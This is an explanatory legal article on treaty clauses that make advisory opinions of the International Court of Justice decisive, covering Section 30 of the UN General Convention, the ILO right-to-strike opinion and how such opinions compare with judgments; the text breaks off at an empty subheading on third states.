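# Treaty clauses that make advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice binding

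## What is an advisory opinion, and how can a treaty make one binding?

An advisory opinion is the answer of the International Court of Justice, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, to a legal question from an authorised international body. Neither the body that asked nor a state whose conduct the question concerns has a legal duty to follow the opinion by default. A treaty can make an opinion binding on its own parties through a binding-opinion clause, in which they promise in advance to accept the Court's opinion as decisive or binding. The best-known example is Section 30 of the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*, usually called the General Convention. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in February 1946 and proposed it to every member for accession.

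### The Court's two functions

The Court decides disputes between states and advises international bodies. These powers come from the UN Charter and the Court's own Statute, which is annexed to the Charter and forms part of it. Every UN member is automatically a party to both.

Contentious jurisdiction is the power to decide a case by binding judgment. Article 34(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice provides that only "states may be parties in cases before the Court." People, companies and international organisations, including the UN, therefore cannot bring a case or be sued in one.

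The states concerned must also have consented. *The Court at a glance*, an introductory page from the Court, lists three ways to consent. Two states that already have a dispute may sign a special agreement to submit it to the Court. A state may deposit a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same. States may also consent through a compromissory clause in a treaty, which provides in advance that disputes about the treaty may go to a court or tribunal. More than 300 treaties contain a compromissory clause that names the Court.

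A judgment binds the parties in that particular case, is final and cannot be appealed. Under Article 94 of the Charter of the United Nations, each member undertakes to comply. If the losing state does not, the other side may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment.

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs, and specialised agencies such as the International Labour Organization, may ask only with the General Assembly's authorisation, and only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". States cannot request an opinion themselves, so a government that wants one has to persuade one of these bodies to ask for it.

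Article 65 of the Statute requires a written request with an exact statement of the question, accompanied by the relevant documents. The Court's Registrar then notifies all states entitled to appear before the Court. States and organisations likely to have useful information may submit written statements, comment on one another's statements and speak at a hearing. Article 68 lets the Court apply the procedural rules for contentious cases wherever it thinks they fit.

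In practice, the proceedings can look much like a trial. In 1998 the Court heard argument on whether a UN human rights expert was immune from defamation suits in Malaysia. The UN's Legal Counsel spoke for the organisation, while Malaysia sent its Solicitor General and a Cambridge professor of international law. Formally, though, the Court was answering a question from a UN organ, and there was no applicant or respondent.

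The Court may also decline to answer, since under Article 65 it "may" give an opinion. It has said that only "compelling reasons" should lead it to refuse. According to Oellers-Frahm's *Lawmaking Through Advisory Opinions?* (2011), it had never until then used this discretion to refuse a request.

The exclusion of states from requesting advisory opinions goes back to the creation of the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, after the First World War. There was serious debate then about whether an international court should give advice at all. The worry was that states would prefer advice they could ignore to a binding judgment. John Bassett Moore, one of the judges, thought that a duty to give advice which the recipient was free to reject would put a court below a tribunal of conciliation. According to Oellers-Frahm, the solution was to allow requests only from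 bodies that could not be parties to a contentious case, so that advice would not displace adjudication.

By contrast, any member of the Organization of American States may ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion, and that court has had to guard against requests that overlap with contentious cases.

Advisory opinions have never been wholly separate from disputes. The League of Nations Covenant allowed requests on "any dispute or question", and the Permanent Court gave 27 opinions between 1922 and 1940, most of which arose from live disputes. The drafters of the UN Charter dropped the word "dispute" and allowed requests on "any legal question". The present Court can still give an opinion on a matter over which states disagree, but it has held that the advisory function may not be used to get around a state's refusal to accept its jurisdiction.

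An advisory opinion, "as such", has no binding force, as the Court said in its 1950 opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly usually passes a resolution accepting the opinions it receives, but voting for the resolution places no individual obligation on a state. Opinions still carry considerable authority, and a state that acts in line with one can rely on it to justify its conduct.

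### Disputes between an organisation and a state

These rules leave a gap, because international organisations conclude treaties, own property and send staff into nearly every country, and they have disputes with governments over all of these. In 1949, in the *Reparation for Injuries* opinion, the Court held that an international organisation could bring a claim against a state, and the UN relied on that opinion to obtain compensation from Israel. The UN may present such a claim to a government, negotiate, or go to arbitration if the government agrees, but it cannot file an application with the Court, and no state can file one against it.

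In the dispute with Malaysia, for example, the UN Secretary-General maintained that the expert had spoken in the course of a UN mission and was therefore immune, but the Malaysian courts did not accept that finding as conclusive. The two sides disagreed about how to read a treaty, which is a common subject of lawsuits. Yet the UN could bring the matter to the Court only through a request from its Economic and Social Council, one of the organs the General Assembly has authorised to ask for advisory opinions.

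Differences of this sort still arise. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly requested an opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN and other organisations, and its *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) mentioned the interpretation or application of the General Convention among the points at issue with Israel. The Court held in its October 2025 opinion that a state worried about abuse of UN immunities must use the Section 30 framework, according to the summary in *ICJ Advisory Opinion Key Conclusions Relating to UNRWA* (2025).

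The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that works on developing international law, has also considered this gap. In 2024 it discussed why judicial settlement is so rarely available when an organisation is a party to a dispute, and one speaker urged it to try to expand the role of international courts. In 2026 it was still finalising the first reading of draft guidelines on such disputes.

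*Try Again Fail Again Fail Better*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, suggested three options for the Commission: propose an amendment to the Court's Statute, elaborate on the practice of "binding" advisory opinions, or write the statute of a new tribunal. Amendment is the most direct option but probably the least likely because, like amending the UN Charter, it requires ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A treaty clause that makes advisory opinions binding leaves the Statute unchanged and needs only the agreement of the treaty's parties.

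### The text of Section 30

The General Convention sets out the legal protection the UN needs to work in its members' territory. The UN's property and assets are immune from legal process unless it waives the immunity, and its premises are inviolable. Officials are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and experts on mission have similar protection. By 1998, 137 states were parties. Under Section 35, the treaty is in force "as between the United Nations and every Member" that has acceded, so a member owes its obligations to the organisation as well as to other states.

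Two provisions deal with disputes. Section 29 covers private claims, such as a contractor's unpaid bill, and requires the UN itself to provide suitable means of settling them. Section 30, which is three sentences long, covers disagreements about the Convention.

The opening sentence requires "all differences arising out of the interpretation or application" of the Convention to be referred to the Court, unless the parties to a particular difference agree on another mode of settlement, such as negotiation or arbitration. The UN and Malaysia spent several months of 1998 trying to settle their difference before the UN requested an advisory opinion.

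The special rule for the UN comes next. If a difference arises between the organisation and a member, "a request shall be made for an advisory opinion on any legal question involved". The request must follow Article 96 of the Charter and Article 65 of the Statute. (The French text switches here from *contestation* to *différend*, while the English keeps "difference".) Three features of this wording matter for anyone who wants to copy it.

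- The sentence does not name the body that is to make the request. Article 96 supplies the answer, and it leaves out the member state. A government with a grievance against the UN depends on a vote in an organ of its opponent.
- "Shall" sounds mandatory, but the Charter says that an organ "may" ask and the Statute says that the Court "may" answer. The clause does not remove either discretion.
- Only the legal question goes to the Court. The difference as a whole may include contested facts or a sum of money, and these reach the judges only so far as the question brings them in.

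The last sentence makes the opinion binding, which an ordinary advisory opinion is not: "The opinion given by the Court shall be accepted as decisive by the parties." The parties here are the UN and the member that disagrees with it, not the other states that have joined the Convention.

The Malaysian request, made more than fifty years after the Convention's adoption, was the first to refer to Section 30. In its opinion, *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), the Court distinguished the advisory nature of its own task from the effects that parties to a dispute may wish to give to its answer "in their mutual relations". Those effects come from a separate agreement outside the Charter and the Statute, in this case Section 30, which does not change how the Court works or reasons.

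A private contract offers a rough parallel. A buyer and a seller may agree to accept a surveyor's valuation as the price of a house. The surveyor values the house as for any other client, and the contract obliges the buyer and seller to accept the figure. Lawyers disagree about how far a "decisive" opinion resembles a judgment.

### Why the clause has two routes

The opening sentence of Section 30 grants the Court contentious jurisdiction, though the section is easy to misread as a way of avoiding it. Article 36(1) of the Statute extends the Court's jurisdiction to matters "specially provided for" in treaties in force, and a promise to refer all differences to the Court is such a provision. The sentence therefore works as an ordinary compromissory clause between two states that have accepted it.

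Suppose that a state's police arrest another country's delegate on the way to a UN meeting. The Convention protects delegates from arrest, so if both states have accepted Section 30, the delegate's country can sue and obtain a judgment, which Article 94 of the Charter requires the parties to obey. If the police instead arrest a UN official over a report written for the organisation, the complaint belongs to the UN. Under Section 20, the official's immunity exists in the UN's interests, and the Secretary-General decides whether to waive it or insist on it. The UN cannot sue, because Article 34 of the Court's Statute allows only states to be parties to cases, so the dispute goes to the Court as a request for an advisory opinion.

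The drafters therefore designed that route for a party that could not appear in a contentious case, not for states that were unwilling to. Ago (1991), in *"Binding" Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice*, wrote of a possible "dual application" of the advisory procedure, which can advise an organ and, where a treaty provides for it, also settle a dispute that an organisation could not litigate. The second use still requires consent, which Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the International Law Commission, finds in the state's ratification of the treaty that contains the clause.

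The parties to a treaty on artificial intelligence might refuse to let one another sue before the Court, yet still want authoritative rulings on what the treaty requires of them. Could a clause modelled on Section 30 of the General Convention provide those rulings if the treaty included only the advisory route, without the contentious jurisdiction that accompanies it in the Convention?

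## Which treaties give the Court's opinions special effect, and how do their wordings differ?

States attached consequences to advisory opinions more than twenty years before Section 30 of the General Convention obliged the UN and its members to accept an opinion as "decisive". The treaties now in force use several formulas, which differ in who must act on the opinion and whether that person or body may depart from it.

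### Agreements under the League of Nations

In November 1921 France issued decrees that conferred French nationality on many people born in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco. Some were British subjects, and Britain took its objection to the Council of the League of Nations. France replied that nationality was a domestic matter, outside the Council's powers. In October 1922 the two governments agreed that the Council should ask the Permanent Court of International Justice whether France was right on this point. They also agreed to submit the whole dispute to arbitration or judicial settlement if the Court thought the matter was not solely domestic.

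The Court gave that answer in February 1923, and the governments settled the dispute by an exchange of notes in May. Under their agreement, the opinion obliged them to go on to a further procedure, but neither side promised to accept the judges' view of the decrees themselves.

The founders of the International Labour Organization (ILO) preferred a standing rule. Under Article 423 of the Treaty of Versailles, now Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution, any question or dispute about the interpretation of the Constitution or of a labour convention goes to the Court "for decision". The ILO could not approach the Permanent Court directly, so the League Council submitted its questions for it. The Court answered six of them between 1922 and 1932.

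The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), a background report by the organisation's secretariat, traces how each of the six opinions came about. France prompted two of them, both about the ILO's powers over agriculture. The employers' group prompted another in 1926, on whether the ILO could regulate the personal work of employers. The quickest opinion took 24 days and the slowest took six months.

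Only the last of the six concerned the meaning of a labour convention. In 1932 the United Kingdom wanted to know whether the 1919 convention on women's night work covered women in supervisory or management posts who did no manual work. The Court answered, by six votes to five, that it did. Two years later the International Labour Conference, the ILO's assembly, adopted a revised convention that exempted women in responsible management positions. By changing the text, the ILO treated the Court's reading as settled despite the close vote. This is only one case, but it is the best early evidence of how the ILO understood "for decision".

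### The wordings in use today

| Clause | Operative words | Who must act on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| General Convention (1946), Section 30 | "shall be accepted as decisive by the parties" | The UN and the member concerned |
| Specialised Agencies Convention (1947), Section 32 | "shall be accepted as decisive by the parties" | The agency and the member concerned |
| International Atomic Energy Agency privileges agreement (1959), Section 34 | "shall be accepted as decisive by the parties" | The Agency and the member concerned |
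| UN–US Headquarters Agreement (1947), Section 21 | "having regard to the opinion of the Court" | A tribunal of three arbitrators |
| ILO Constitution, Article 37(1) | "shall be referred for decision to the International Court of Justice" | Not specified |
| ILO Constitution, Article 37(2) | "shall be binding upon any tribunal established in virtue of this paragraph" | An ILO tribunal for interpreting conventions, if the ILO creates one |

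Other treaties that use "decisive" include the 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations and the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking. The statutes of some administrative tribunals used "binding".

### "Accepted as decisive"

The United Nations' 1947 *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* gives bodies such as the ILO and the World Health Organization much the same protection as the General Convention gives the UN. It came into force in December 1948 and had 130 parties by mid-2025. When a state joins, it lists the agencies to which it will apply the convention. An annex for each agency adjusts the standard clauses.

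Section 32 closely follows Section 30 of the General Convention. In the text that East Germany printed in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), the special rule covers a difference between an agency and a member state. The request for an opinion must comply with the agency's agreement with the UN as well as with the Charter and the Statute.

The ILO's agreement, for example, excludes questions about the organisation's relations with the UN or other agencies. Requests may come from the International Labour Conference or from the ILO's executive, the Governing Body, which the Conference authorised to make them in 1949. If the ILO and a member state disagreed about the taxation of the organisation's property, the Governing Body would probably vote on whether to request an opinion. Governments hold 28 of its 56 seats, employers 14 and workers 14. The state would need the body to approve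 a request, as it would under Section 30, but half of the voters would not represent governments.

The 1947 convention also gives states a remedy that the General Convention lacks. Under Section 24, a state that suspects an agency of abusing a privilege must first consult the agency. If that fails, the question whether an abuse has occurred goes to the Court under Section 32. If the Court finds an abuse, the state may, after notifying the agency, withhold the benefit of that privilege. An opinion in the state's favour would thus give it a specific right, so it would not have to work out what accepting the opinion as decisive entailed.

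The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a separate privileges agreement because it is not formally a specialised agency. Its board approved the text in 1959 and invited members to accept it. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, the text "in general follows" the 1947 convention, and it first came into force for Finland and West Germany in the summer of 1960.

Section 34 of the IAEA agreement departs from the General Convention in one way that a drafter might want to copy. The General Convention mentions the parties' freedom to choose another mode of settlement only in the opening sentence of its settlement clause, which covers all differences. The IAEA text, printed in the same East German Gesetzblatt der DDR, repeats this condition in the sentence about the organisation itself. The duty to request an opinion arises if the Agency and the member "do not agree on any other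 mode of settlement", so the two sides are clearly free to choose arbitration or continue negotiating.

During the Cold War, communist states rejected treaty wording that made the Court's opinions "decisive". On joining the 1947 convention, the Soviet Union made a reservation, reproduced in *Privileges and immunities of specialized agencies*, that required all parties to agree to each referral to the Court. The reservation expressly covered the sentence in Section 32 about accepting the opinion as decisive. Bulgaria made a similar reservation to Section 34 of the IAEA agreement and withdrew it in 1994, according to the IAEA's record of reservations. These reservations imply that both governments regarded a "decisive" opinion as more than ordinary advice.

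### "Having regard to the opinion"

The United States and the UN signed their Headquarters Agreement in June 1947. It governs the UN's presence in New York and obliges the US authorities not to impede travel by people with official business there. Under Section 21, any dispute about the agreement that is not settled by negotiation or another agreed method goes to three arbitrators for a "final decision". The UN Secretary-General names one arbitrator, the US Secretary of State names another, and these two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses the third.

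Either side may ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court on a legal question that arises during the arbitration. Until the opinion arrives, both sides must observe any interim decision of the arbitrators. The arbitrators then give their final decision "having regard to" the opinion.

A duty to have regard to an opinion is weaker than a duty to accept it. Arbitrators under Section 21 must consider the Court's opinion and would no doubt hesitate to contradict it, but the text does not forbid them to. But Section 21 arbitration ends in a binding award on the whole dispute, including contested facts and remedies, while a "decisive" opinion under Section 30 settles only the legal question that the requesting body chose to ask. Section 21 might therefore resolve more of the dispute, provided that the arbitration takes place.

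In 1974 the General Assembly invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to take part in the Assembly's work, and the PLO had kept an observer mission in New York since then. In December 1987 the United States enacted the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it unlawful from 21 March 1988 to maintain an office in the country at the PLO's direction or with its money, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The State Department had opposed closing the mission. Secretary of State George Shultz had written to a senator in January 1987 that the United States was obliged to let the mission's staff enter and remain.

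The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invoked Section 21 in January 1988. The UN named its arbitrator in February, but the United States did not name one. At first it argued that no dispute existed yet, since it had not enforced the Act. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the Court, as a matter of urgency, whether the United States was obliged to enter into arbitration. Nine days later the US Attorney General notified the PLO that it had to close the mission, and the US delegation told the UN that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose".

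The Assembly made its request under its general power in Article 96 of the Charter, not under the part of Section 21 that provides for advisory opinions. That part applies to questions that arise during an arbitration, whereas the Assembly was asking whether an arbitration had to take place. The opinion therefore had no binding force of its own, and there was no arbitral tribunal to have regard to it.

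The Court shortened its procedure and answered on 26 April, within eight weeks. It held unanimously that the United States had to arbitrate.

The judges first had to decide whether there was a dispute, because the US government had never argued that closing the mission was compatible with the Headquarters Agreement. They held that a dispute can exist even if a party does not defend its conduct. It was enough that the UN had protested against what it considered a breach and that the United States had continued with it. The government had meanwhile sued in New York to close the mission, but that lawsuit did not count as an agreed method of settlement because the UN had not agreed to it. The Act did not change the obligation to arbitrate either, because international law prevails over domestic law. The Court left the arbitrators to decide whether closure would breach the agreement.

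The United States still named no arbitrator and waited for the outcome of its lawsuit. In May the Assembly endorsed the opinion and urged the US government to comply, without result. On 29 June Judge Edmund Palmieri of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled against the government. American courts read a statute as consistent with a treaty unless Congress has clearly shown an intent to override it, and Palmieri found no such intent towards the Headquarters Agreement. He therefore held that the Act did not apply to the PLO's mission. He also held that he had no power to order the government to arbitrate. In August the government announced that it would not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

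The UN thus got the result it wanted, but from a domestic court applying a domestic rule of interpretation. Section 21 had failed because it needed the other side's cooperation. The Court's President can appoint the third arbitrator if the first two cannot agree on one, but nobody can appoint an arbitrator for a party that refuses to name its own. The Court had dealt with the same defect in 1950, in its second opinion on the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, when it held that the UN Secretary-General could not appoint the third member of a treaty commission if one of the parties had failed to appoint its own. A clause modelled on Section 30 does not have this weakness, because the member state has no appointment to make and cannot stop the request by refusing to take part.

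Visa refusals have raised the same question about Section 21 ever since. In November 1988 Shultz refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva so that he could speak. From 2019, after complaints from Iran, Russia and others, the Assembly's resolutions on relations with the host country called for serious consideration of steps under Section 21 if such problems remained unresolved. In August 2025, shortly before the Assembly's annual debate, the State Department denied or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. The Assembly voted in September to let Abbas speak by video. In both Palestinian cases, the Assembly worked around the refusal, which was quicker than arbitration would have been but left the legal question undecided.

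### "Referred for decision"

The case for treating an opinion under Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution as binding rests mainly on the word "decision". The article does not contain a promise to accept the Court's answer or impose a duty on arbitrators. The present Court first had occasion to consider the provision when the ILO asked it about the right to strike.

The dispute concerned the ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948, on freedom of association and the right to organise, which does not mention strikes. The ILO's Committee of Experts, made up of independent specialists, reviews how governments apply conventions. It gradually concluded that the convention protects strikes, and fully explained this view in 1992. The employers' group had begun to object in 1989. It argued that the drafters never intended to include strikes and that the Committee had no authority to interpret conventions.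 The workers' group supported the Committee on both points.

The disagreement kept the ILO Conference committee that examines individual countries' records from considering any cases in 2012, because the employers' representatives would not discuss those involving a right to strike.

The workers' group asked in July 2023 for a referral to the Court, and 36 governments supported it. The employers wanted the ILO to negotiate a protocol on strikes instead. The International Organisation of Employers objected in its statement *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope* that the ILO had failed to use dialogue among its own members. The Governing Body approved the referral on 10 November 2023 by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, and declined the next day to put a protocol on the Conference's agenda.

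#### What the ILO thought it was asking for

The International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, believed the Court's answer would be binding. Its background report ends with a chart of the advisory procedure, whose last entry is that an opinion "has binding effect under ILO constitutional theory and practice". The Office also drafted a resolution for the Governing Body that acknowledged the "final and binding nature" of any opinion the Court gave.

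The Governing Body did not adopt those words. The final text, printed in the ILO's *The Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2023), emphasises that under Article 37(1) any referral to the Court is "for decision on the question or dispute referred". The majority kept the Constitution's strongest phrase but left out the Office's explanation of it, so the resolution supports the Office's view less than the draft would have.

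The two sides' earlier statements give the Court's opinion more weight, because both relied on the premise that the Court had final authority over interpretation. Before the referral, the employers maintained that the Committee of Experts' findings could not bind anyone, since under Article 37 only the Court could give a binding interpretation. The workers defended the Committee's readings as valid, subject to any binding interpretation by the Court. The groups disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether to refer the dispute to the Court.

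The wording of the ILO Constitution can support either view of whether the Court's opinions under Article 37(1) are binding. Under Article 31, the Court's decision on a complaint that one member has brought against another for breaching a convention "shall be final". Article 37(1) has no such phrase, so a reader could infer that the drafters knew how to make a ruling final and did not do so here. But Article 37(2) allows the ILO to set up a small tribunal for questions about conventions, and makes any applicable judgment or advisory opinion of the Court binding on that tribunal. The ILO has never created the tribunal. It would be strange if the tribunal had to follow an opinion while the Governing Body that referred cases to it could disregard that opinion.

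#### What the Court answered

In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, delivered on 21 May 2026, the Court found by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against. All fourteen judges agreed that the Court had jurisdiction and should answer.

The majority began with Article 3 of the convention, which allows workers' organisations to organise their "activities" and formulate their programmes. Strikes can fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities", and protecting them fits the convention's purpose of improving working conditions through freedom of association. The Court found further support in human rights treaties, in the practice of most of the states that had ratified the convention, and in the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, to which it gave "great weight". The records of the 1948 negotiations,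 on which the employers had relied, were inconclusive.

The Court derived its jurisdiction from the Charter, the Statute and the ILO's agreement with the UN, as it would for any specialised agency. It considered Article 37(1) only when deciding whether to use its discretion to refuse to answer. One participant had argued that an answer would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent, and that the ILO should settle it internally.

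The Court replied in paragraph 36 of the opinion. It quoted Article 37(1), including the words "for decision", and noted that the ILO's rules did not require the organisation to exhaust its internal procedures first. The Governing Body had used "one of the options provided for in the constituent instrument". The request also fitted the purpose of the advisory function, which is to give organisations opinions that will "assist them in the future exercise of their functions".

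Paragraph 36 therefore establishes that an organisation can use a clause of this kind to bring an internal dispute before the Court, but not what effect the Court's answer has. The Court neither accepted nor rejected the Office's view that the opinion would be binding, and its description of its role as assistance is, if anything, closer to the usual account of advisory opinions. It had no need to discuss binding effect in order to interpret Convention No. 87, because any such effect would come from a separate agreement, as in the Malaysian case of 1999.

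#### Why the press called it non-binding

Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) described the opinion as "not binding". The Pioneer's *UN’s top court says right to strike protected by key labour treaty* said that advisory opinions are not legally binding but "carry significant weight". Labour lawyers took the same view in Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the case, *The Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, which called the opinion "formally not legally binding" but said its legal, political and moral weight is enormous.

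These descriptions apply the general rule correctly, and nothing in the opinion itself suggests an exception. The possible exception comes from the ILO Constitution and the organisation's use of it, which news reports did not discuss. If the Constitution had a clause like Section 32 of the Specialised Agencies Convention, reporters could have quoted the word "decisive". Article 37(1) contains only the phrase "for decision", and the text that might have explained it had been removed from the resolution two and a half years earlier.

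It is also unclear whom the opinion would bind. Section 32 identifies the agency and the member in dispute. But the dispute over strikes was between two groups inside the ILO, neither of which is a state or a party to Convention No. 87. The Court acknowledged their position by inviting six employers', workers' and cooperative organisations to submit statements, which it does not ordinarily do for private bodies. Article 37(1) does not specify whether its "decision" binds these groups, the ILO's organs, the 158 states that have ratified the convention or all 187 ILO members, including those, such as the United States, that have not ratified it.

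The Office's view is strongest for the ILO's own organs. The Governing Body referred the question under the organisation's constitution to end an internal dispute, so it could hardly keep treating the question as open. The argument is weaker for states, since none expressly promised to accept the result. But this may matter less for them, because a state that has ratified Convention No. 87 is already bound by it, and the Court has now interpreted it. A government that denied any right to strike would have to argue that the Court had misread the treaty, and would probably persuade very few people.

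#### How much the answer decided

Even if the opinion binds everyone in the ILO, the Court stated that it does not determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike. Much of the employers' complaint had been about those details. They said the Committee of Experts had developed a minutely detailed law of strikes and found fault with national restrictions in at least nine out of ten of the cases it examined.

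The workers' original request included a second question, on whether the Committee had the authority to specify the limits of the right and the conditions for exercising it. The Office kept this question in its draft, but the Governing Body voted on a text without it. Some participants asked the Court to look beyond the remaining question. The judges declined because restoring a question that the Governing Body had deliberately removed would replace that body's assessment with their own. The body that writes the question therefore decides how much of the dispute the opinion can settle, whatever force a treaty clause gives the opinion.

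On the day of the opinion, the Office announced in a release quoted by Third World Network that the Governing Body was expected to consider the matter and any follow-up at its 358th session in November 2026. The Conference committee that broke down in 2012 has since then avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on individual countries. If the committee began to address the right to strike again, relying on the Court's answer, that would be better evidence that the ILO considers the question decided than another resolution on the meaning of Article 37.

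## What legal force does a decisive opinion have?

A UN member that disregards a decisive opinion breaks the treaty in which it promised to accept the opinion. It does not break the Court's Statute, which imposes no duty to follow advisory opinions, or Article 94 of the UN Charter, which requires members to comply with the Court's decisions in cases to which they are parties. Most of the differences between a decisive opinion and a judgment follow from this.

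### Where the duty comes from

The duty to accept a decisive opinion comes from the treaty alone, as the International Court of Justice held in paragraph 25 of its 1999 opinion on the UN expert in Malaysia. The Court's task remained advisory, even though the UN's Economic and Social Council had repeated the closing words of Section 30 in its request. The UN and Malaysia acknowledged that they had to accept the opinion as decisive.

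The Court had taken this position in 1956, in an opinion about employees of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. The clause in that case called the Court's opinions "binding". The Court accepted that this gave them more force than the Charter and the Statute do, but held that the binding effect "in no wise affects the way in which the Court functions". In 1999 the Court quoted this passage and described the two clauses' language as similar, so the choice between "decisive" and "binding" probably makes no legal difference.

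Similarly, according to Priess (2026) in *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions*, a state or organisation outside a case may agree to be bound by the judgment, and its duty then comes from that agreement.

On this theory, an opinion binds only those who have promised to accept it. Roberto Ago, a judge of the Court, applied this principle strictly to the ILO in *"Binding" Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice*. Since the ILO had never created its own tribunal for interpreting conventions, Ago thought any request from the Governing Body could lead only to an ordinary opinion, without decisive effect. To answer Ago, the ILO's secretariat would have to find that promise in the words "for decision".

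The duty also depends on whether the treaty remains in force for the state. A member cannot easily leave the General Convention, because Section 35 keeps it in force for as long as the state belongs to the UN. Many other treaties allow withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen, so a departing state could probably avoid being bound by future opinions, but not by one that the Court had already given.

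A judgment also ranks higher than a decisive opinion. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. Article 94 makes compliance with a judgment a Charter obligation. Accepting an opinion under Section 30 is not a Charter obligation, although a state or the UN could sometimes tie the opinion to one, such as the duty in Article 105 to respect the UN's immunities.

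### How a decisive opinion compares with a judgment

| Point | Judgment | Decisive opinion under Section 30 | Settled or disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The states that are parties to the case | The UN and the member concerned | Settled |
| Reopening the same question | Res judicata prevents it | The Statute has no rule | Disputed |
| Interpretation | Either party may ask the Court (Article 60) | A requesting body may ask for another opinion | Mostly settled |
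| Revision | A party may apply if a decisive new fact emerges (Article 61) | No equivalent procedure, though another request is possible | Unsettled |
| Security Council enforcement | Available under Article 94(2) of the Charter | Not available under Article 94(2) | Settled by the text |
| Third states | No duty to comply | No duty to comply | Settled, but lawyers disagree about how much authority opinions carry |
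| National courts | Domestic law determines the effect | Domestic law determines the effect | Settled in principle, varied in practice |

Priess explains that the binding part of a judgment consists of the operative provisions, each of which the judges vote on separately, and any reasons needed to understand or carry them out. The judges also vote at the end of an advisory opinion, but on answers to the question put to the Court. Sthoeger points out in *How Do States React to Advisory Opinions?* that advisory opinions "lack operative clauses requiring compliance".

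How the question is drafted matters even when the parties have promised to accept the answer. If a decisive opinion finds only that an expert was immune, the government must still work out what to do about the lawsuits. In 1998 the Economic and Social Council avoided this problem by asking about Malaysia's legal obligations as well as the expert's immunity, which allowed the Court to list specific duties.

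#### Can the parties reopen the question?

Res judicata means that the parties cannot overturn the judgment or litigate the same matter again. The rule against litigating again applies only if the parties, the relief they seek and the legal basis of the claim are all the same.

Articles 59 to 61 of the Statute, from which lawyers derive res judicata, concern decisions and judgments. The main dispute in the academic literature is whether a decisive opinion is also res judicata. Ago noted that Shabtai Rosenne, who wrote the standard work on the Court, and the Italian scholar Paolo Benvenuti reached opposite conclusions. Benvenuti also thought that a binding opinion deprived the organisation of other powers in the matter, particularly the power to conciliate or mediate. On that view, the UN could not accept a ruling that its expert was immune and then offer to mediate between the expert and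 the government.

In *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), an ordinary advisory proceeding, the Court considered an objection that its earlier opinions had already dealt with the question. It treated those opinions as a possible reason to decline to answer at its discretion, but not as a legal bar, and it rejected the objection because the request raised a specific issue that had not emerged earlier. If the Court took the same approach under Section 30, a requesting body could ask again after an opinion it disliked. The member could reply that the UN had already promised to accept the first opinion as decisive, which is a good argument from the treaty even if res judicata does not apply.

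Interpretation is easier, because the body that requested an advisory opinion can ask the Court a further question about it. A member state has no right to ask for an explanation, whereas any party to a case can ask the Court to explain its judgment under Article 60. In November 1954 the General Assembly asked whether a proposed voting rule correctly interpreted the Court's 1950 opinion on South West Africa, and the Court answered in June 1955. If the UN and a member disagreed about the meaning of a decisive opinion, that would probably be a new difference under Section 30, so "a request shall be made" for another opinion.

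Revision raises more doubt. Article 61 allows a party to seek revision of a judgment because of a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time. The party must apply within six months of discovering the fact and within ten years of the judgment. Opinions have no similar procedure, although their factual basis may be less secure. The 1998 request referred the Court to an account of the facts written by the Secretary-General of the UN, which was itself a party to the dispute, and Malaysia had contested three paragraphs of that account. If such an account later proved wrong, the member would need a requesting body to go back to the Court. It is unclear whether the member would have to keep accepting the first opinion in the meantime.

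#### What happens if a state refuses to comply?

Article 94(2) of the Charter allows only a "party" to a case to turn to the Security Council, and only over a "judgment". A decisive opinion is not a judgment, and advisory proceedings have no parties, so the article does not apply. The UN could still hold the member responsible for breaching the treaty. The Council could also use its other powers if the dispute threatened international peace, but most disputes about immunity do not.

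The lack of recourse to the Security Council matters less in practice than it sounds, because a permanent member can veto enforcement of a judgment against itself or an ally. In 1986, Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with a judgment against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

National courts do not reliably enforce the International Court's judgments. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court about Mexican prisoners was not directly enforceable in American courts, even though it bound the United States internationally. A decisive opinion faces the same obstacle. In its 1999 opinion concerning Malaysia, the International Court held that the government had to communicate the opinion to the Malaysian courts concerned. The judges would then know about the opinion, but domestic law may still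 determine whether they can apply it against a private claimant.

#### What about states outside the dispute?

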